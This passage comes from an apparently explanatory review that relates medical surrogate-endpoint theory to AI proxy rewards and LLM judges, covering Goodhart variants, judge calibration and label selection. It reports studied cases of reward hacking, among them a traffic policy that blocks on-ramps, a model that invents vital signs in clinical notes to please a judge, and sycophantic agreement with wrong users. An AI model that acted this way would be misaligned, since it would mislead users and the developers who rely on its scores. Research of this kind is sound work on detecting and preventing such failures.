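A proxy can also fail when the relationship between score and quality does not change. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified setting with one good output, which represents many equally good ones, and several bad outputs. The good output has a true reward of 0 and each bad output has a true reward of −1. The judge also scores the good output 0, but it mistakenly gives every bad output a positive score, γ. Before training, the model produces a bad output with a small probability, ε.

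They assume that training balances a higher score against staying close to the original model, which is the aim of the standard methods. This balance has an exact solution:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β is the strength of optimisation. The share of bad outputs after training is therefore

ε e^(βγ) ÷ (1 − ε + ε e^(βγ)).

If 1% of outputs are bad at the start and the judge scores them 1, the share of bad outputs rises to 7% at strength 2, 60% at strength 5 and 99.6% at strength 10. The average score rises from 0.01 to 0.996, while the average quality falls from −0.01 to −0.996.

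Yet the score determines the quality exactly. An output that scores 0 has quality 0, and an output that scores 1 has quality −1, whichever policy produced it. So the main condition holds, and the score is prognostic too. The product formula for a surrogate with two values gives

change in quality = 0.986 × (−1),

where 0.986 is the rise in the share of high-scoring outputs and −1 is the difference in quality between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Prentice's conditions ensure that this difference is not zero, but they allow it to be negative. They concern whether a treatment has an effect, and training here has a large effect on both endpoints. A designer who maximises a score also needs quality to rise with the score, over the whole range that training can reach.

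Trial data usually make the direction clear, because there are many patients at each level of the surrogate. In the stylised model, the developers could easily miss it. The judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is only 0.04, and someone who checks 50 of those outputs at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones.

According to the formula for the trained policy, if two answers to a prompt have the same score, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their proportions do not change. The mix of good and bad answers at each score is therefore the same before and after training. On this idealised account, Prentice's main condition holds for each prompt whatever the judge is like, even if it assigns scores at random, so the condition can't be used to distinguish a safe proxy from a dangerous one.

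The confident-sounding answers could violate the criterion partly because "high" was a coarse category. If those answers scored 10 and the honest ones scored 9, training would favour the 10s and change the mix within "high". Real training also departs from the formula, as Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge. An update that rewards a trick in one answer may spread the trick to many others.

Schultzberg proves a related result about deciding whether to release product changes. Prentice's conditions can hold exactly within every change even when the effect on the score does not predict whether the effect on users is good or bad. This would happen if, for example, higher scores meant happier users in half of all changes and unhappier users in the other half. Conversely, effects on the score can match effects on users perfectly across changes even though Prentice's conditions fail within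 each one.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

AI researchers usually discuss failures of this sort under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. Some have closer medical counterparts than others:

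| Variant | What goes wrong | Nearest medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Stopping a trial early on a good surrogate result, as with bevacizumab |
| Extremal | The usual relationship does not hold at extreme scores | Possibly, raising HDL far above its normal range |
| Causal | Acting on the score breaks its link with the goal | Suppressing premature heartbeats |
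| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the score | None in the body, though drug companies may favour convenient endpoints |

The causal variant matches best. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the grades but teaches nobody anything. If premature beats are mainly a sign of a damaged heart, the drugs that suppressed them did much the same. (That the drugs also killed people is a further harm, which this variant does not explain.)

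Regressional effects do not violate Prentice's main condition. If the score is quality plus random error, the top-scoring outputs will tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but the expected quality at each score stays the same, so someone who knows that an output scoring 9 usually has a quality of 7 is not misled. In one of the paper's models of the extremal variant, quality also depends only on the score, but it follows a different rule above some threshold. The stylised model is an example of this variant, since its problem occurs in a region that ordinary outputs rarely reach. In the causal and adversarial variants, someone's action changes the relationship between score and quality, so the main condition fails.

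The adversarial variant includes the "cobra effect", named after a story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training on a proxy reward is similar in that developers reward a metric, and training raises the metric through a cause they had overlooked. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

### Is correlation the right property?

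Developers usually defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the true goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this correlation part of its definition of reward hacking. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies. Unlike Prentice's criterion, this definition specifies the direction of the effect on the true reward, with the base policy serving as the control arm.

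One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving the two go together. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The same pattern appeared in all five environments that they tested. The figures are median true rewards, where higher is better:

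| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 |

These are simulations, and in the chatbot case the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. Still, they show that a correlation among ordinary behaviour can disappear under optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much protection a correlation of r gives:

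gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the trained policy often does things that the base policy rarely did.

A variation on the stylised model shows that a proxy can correlate well with quality and still fail under optimisation. Suppose that 49.5% of outputs are mediocre, with score 0 and quality 0, and another 49.5% are good, with score 1 and quality 1. The remaining 1% are bad, with score 2 and quality −1. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.83, and Prentice's main condition holds because each score corresponds to exactly one level of quality. Optimisation at strength 10 nevertheless makes 99.8% of outputs bad. In the inequality, the gain in proxy reward is 2.9 and the square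 root is 5.5, so the lower bound is negative and does not rule out a fall in quality.

A vanishing correlation between the proxy and the goal isn't always a bad sign either. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model optimisation as keeping only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. If the goal and the proxy's error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among the remaining cases falls towards zero while the average goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". The correlation shrinks because the remaining cases have similar scores, so differences in score explain little of the variation in the goal. When the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are independent, the average goal grows at about 0.8 times the rate of the threshold.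 In another of their examples, the error is much more prone to extreme values and is largest when the goal is low, so raising the threshold drives the goal down to its minimum.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argued that a surrogate should be judged by whether proposed improvements in it are matched by improvements in the target, rather than by correlation, and that optimisation stops being useful once they are not matched. The talk uses the example of the Watt governor, a device that adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. This test handles both of the awkward cases above. In the benign case the improvements match although the correlation vanishes, and in the three-score example they stop matching at the top of the scale despite a correlation of 0.83. The test resembles the medical practice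 of plotting effects on the true endpoint against effects on the surrogate across many trials. But a match early in training does not ensure a match later, so developers would have to keep checking.

### How training differs from a trial

A trial compares a few treatments that stay fixed while it runs, whereas training changes the policy after each batch of scores to raise S. Medicine has some of the same selection pressure, because drug companies look for compounds that improve a surrogate, but they can test only a small number in patients. For a proxy to be safe, the relationship between score and quality would have to hold for every policy that training might reach, and nobody can list those policies in advance. This is close to requiring a surrogate that works for any treatment, which Prentice thought it impractical to look for.

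The score also has a different causal role. Antiretroviral drugs save lives by lowering viral load, so HIV researchers can argue that the treatment works through the surrogate. Developers of AI systems cannot argue this, because a judge's score does not affect the answer it grades. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat the score as a second measurement of the output, alongside the expert's verdict, and "not as a causal mediator". Different policies produce answers in different styles, and a judge may give higher scores to some styles, such as longer answers, regardless of quality. The same score can then indicate different quality for different policies, even if the prompts are identical.

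Sometimes the two endpoints are measured on different units of observation. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support system, the judge grades individual replies, while the company wants to know whether customers get their problem solved without contacting it again within seven days. Prentice's condition compares S and Y for the same patient, and this system has no natural equivalent of the patient.

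In other ways AI developers are better placed than medical researchers. They can give both policies the same prompts, so that differences in prompt difficulty don't distort the comparison the way differences in patients' frailty can distort a medical one. And when an expert can assess an answer directly, developers can obtain the true endpoint for any output they choose, which requires some of the expert's time rather than years of follow-up.

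## Surrogate tests applied to AI judges

Developers can use expert verdicts on a few hundred answers to correct an AI judge's scores on thousands of others. The method comes from economics, where researchers often have to assess a programme years before they can observe its results.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the treatment and some short-term outcomes S, but not the long-term outcome Y. The other records S and Y for different people and contains no information about the treatment. Researchers use the second set to estimate the calibration function, which gives the average true outcome at each value of the surrogates:

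μ(s) = E(Y | S = s).

They then apply it to everyone in the experiment and compare the arms:

estimated effect on Y = average of μ(S) under treatment − average of μ(S) under control.

The predicted outcome μ(S) is the surrogate index. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

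Besides random assignment, the method assumes Prentice's main condition and comparability, which means that the relationship between S and Y is the same in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues use online advertising to illustrate how the method can fail. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would predict sales that never happen. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error.

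They tested the index on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of data. They set aside the long-term outcomes for one site and the record of who had received the training for three others. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on employment over the full nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The index can be more precise because it leaves out variation in Y that is unrelated to the surrogates. But this check required the complete data. Normally neither data set records Z, S and Y for the same person, so the assumptions have no testable consequences.

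### Auditing the judge on each new model

AI developers can fill this gap by paying for expert labels on a new model's answers, and Landesberg and Narayan built their method around that option. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and collected answers from five policies: a Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and one designed to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap model, scored every answer. Scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, were treated as the true quality.

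They estimated the calibration function from labelled answers by the first policy. With 5% of those answers labelled (about 250), the method put 99% of pairs of policies in the right order. The average over all the sample sizes and labelling rates they tried was 94%. Raw judge scores already achieved 91%, so calibration improved the ranking only modestly. It improved the estimates of quality much more. The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true average, while the calibrated ones, which allowed for uncertainty in the calibration, contained it about 95% of the time.

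The audit checks whether the calibration function f still works for a new policy. Developers label a small sample of that policy's answers and test whether the average error is zero:

E(Y − f(S) | Z) = 0.

Three of the four new policies passed. The unhelpful one failed because its answers were on average 0.31 worse than the calibrated scores predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was still correctly ranked last, so the method kept the ranking but did not report a quality estimate for that policy. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065.

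Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that passing this audit is weaker than meeting Prentice's condition, which must hold at every score. If a new model's high-scoring answers are worse than predicted and its low-scoring answers are better, the errors can cancel. They suggest checking ten bands of scores separately when this matters.

A small sample can also miss an error in the average. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 labelled answers from their public data and found a correlation of 0.39 between judge and reference scores. The reference scores had a standard deviation of 0.23, and after a linear correction the remaining errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. With 100 labels, developers would know the average error to within about 0.04 in either direction. They could detect an error of 0.31, but not a smaller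 one that could still reverse a close comparison.

Treating GPT-5's scores as the truth further limits the result. OpenAI made both the judge and the reference model, and any bias they share would count as quality. The experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, but not that they can predict what users or experts think.

### Language models in place of people

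Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), three researchers at Spotify, applied the surrogate index to A/B tests in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. In an A/B test, a company shows each user one of two versions of a product at random. The researchers considered replacing the users with a language model that predicts their responses. The version shown is Z, the model's prediction is S, and the human response, which is the true endpoint, is Y.

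They used headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, selecting 417 in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Question headlines reduced the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted the click rate for each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions. They then calibrated these averages in three ways:

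| Estimate based on | Effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods can fit curved relationships. The better of their two estimates was still about a third smaller than the human effect, and the data are compatible with a considerably larger shortfall. Persson and colleagues describe both methods as closing the gap because the remaining differences from the human effect were not statistically significant.

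Part of the difficulty is that a model gives different predictions when asked the same question twice. Under a linear calibration, this noise shrinks the estimated effect to a fraction of its true size:

fraction recovered = V ÷ (V + σ² ÷ K).

Here V is the variance across headlines of the model's average prediction, σ² is the variance between repeated predictions for the same headline, and K is the number of predictions per headline. If V and σ² are equal, one prediction per headline recovers half the effect and ten recover 91%. Repeating predictions does not correct a model whose predictions are wrong on average.

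Researchers can test the calibration on past experiments that they held back when fitting it. Linear calibration failed this test and the two flexible methods passed. However, a new treatment may affect people in a way that the model's predictions miss, and nobody can rule this out without human data on that treatment. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls headlines a near-ideal case, since the treatments are short, similar texts and language models were trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click. The assumptions are harder to defend for a new layout or pricing scheme, where a company may have few comparable experiments to learn from. The calibration may also stop working when the provider updates the model.

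### What a correlation hides

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. A judge can be good at comparing averages over thousands of prompts and still be poor at this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To see how useful they were for choosing, Landesberg calculated

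share of possible gain = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of best answers − quality of random picks).

The result was 21%.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led every model to answer poorly, and the judge tended to score all of those answers low. This raises the correlation but does not help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers tied. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all receive the same score, picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74.

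This kind of calibration can't solve the problem if it preserves the order of the scores. When Landesberg applied such a calibration to five judges, their correlations with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain hardly changed. In a test with two candidates, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised the share from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four candidates, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, had an overall correlation of 0.87 and captured 69% of the possible gain. The reference scores in this study are themselves proxies for quality.

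Easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. Including deliberately bad answers raised the original judge's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the decent ones apart. The same caution applies to Sood's argument that judges are more reliable for comparing answers than for measuring their quality. In 26 comparisons on the same prompt where the judge gave different scores, it chose the better answer 22 times. But 18 of the 26 involved the unhelpful policy, and the judge was right in all of them. In the other eight, it was right four times, no better than chance.

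### Does the score add anything?

A score may also repeat what developers already know. Yan and colleagues studied 1,255 runs in which AI agents had to write a software test to detect a known bug. Developers could see whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code, and how much the run cost. The hidden outcome was whether the test also passed with the real fix in place and still failed after an unrelated change. This happened in 208 runs (17%).

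Five judges, all versions of the Qwen3 model, scored the agents' working methods without being told the visible result. Yan and colleagues evaluated predictions of success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Predictions based only on the visible result and cost had an AUC of 0.83. Adding the largest judge's score raised it by 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.081). The other four judges' scores added between 0.014 and 0.023, gains that could be due to chance. Even the largest judge's score added only 0.020 once the predictions included eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read. Because 91% of the successes came from two software projects, the result may not hold for others.

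This is a different question from Prentice's. If T is the visible result and C the cost, Yan and colleagues ask whether

P(Y | T, C, S) ≠ P(Y | T, C),

so that the score adds to what is already known. Prentice asks whether the treatment, here the agent, adds anything to the score. A judge might improve predictions for every agent's runs and still overrate one agent, which would violate Prentice's condition. Conversely, a score that merely copied the visible result could meet Prentice's condition, if the visible result did, while adding no information. Since three agents of different sizes produced the runs, researchers could test Prentice's condition here by checking whether the agent's identity improves the prediction once they know the score.

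### Choosing which outputs to label

After a model has been trained, an audit can show that a judge overrates it. It would be better to correct the judge before training, but labels on typical outputs rarely reveal the errors that training will exploit, as in the stylised model of rare bad outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose that experts instead label outputs that optimisation would favour.

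Their method, envelope sampling, rests on a limit on how much developers lose by training on the corrected judge instead of the true reward:

loss ≤ (β ÷ 2) × C × V.

As before, β is the strength of optimisation. V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining errors on the kinds of output that experts label. C measures how much the labelling sample might under-represent the outputs of a trained model. For example, if a trained model could give some output 50% of the time but that output makes up only 1% of the labelling sample, C is at least 50.

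To minimize C, developers should choose each output for labelling with a probability proportional to the highest probability that any plausible trained model would give it. In practice, they can first train a model on the uncorrected judge, draw outputs from it, and keep a larger share of the less probable ones. After experts label these outputs, the developers correct the judge and then train the final model.

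In the first experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including records of vital signs such as blood pressure, so training encouraged the model to invent them. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions and then trained the model:

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
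|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The method prevented the damage, but the notes were barely better than before training. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the labels and the quality ratings, so physicians might have judged the notes differently.

The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% when the 256 labels came from the envelope. Labelling every right and wrong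 answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model, which rarely gave the wrong answers. The researchers allowed only two answers per question and calculated the effect of optimisation exactly, so the experiment isolates the effect of the choice of labels but does not show how well the method works in ordinary training.

Dandapanthula and colleagues decide which trained models are plausible by assuming that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a chosen distance of the original judge. They acknowledge that this assumption "typically cannot be verified". If the true reward lies outside that distance, the outputs that experts label may again miss the errors that matter, and the limit on the loss no longer applies.
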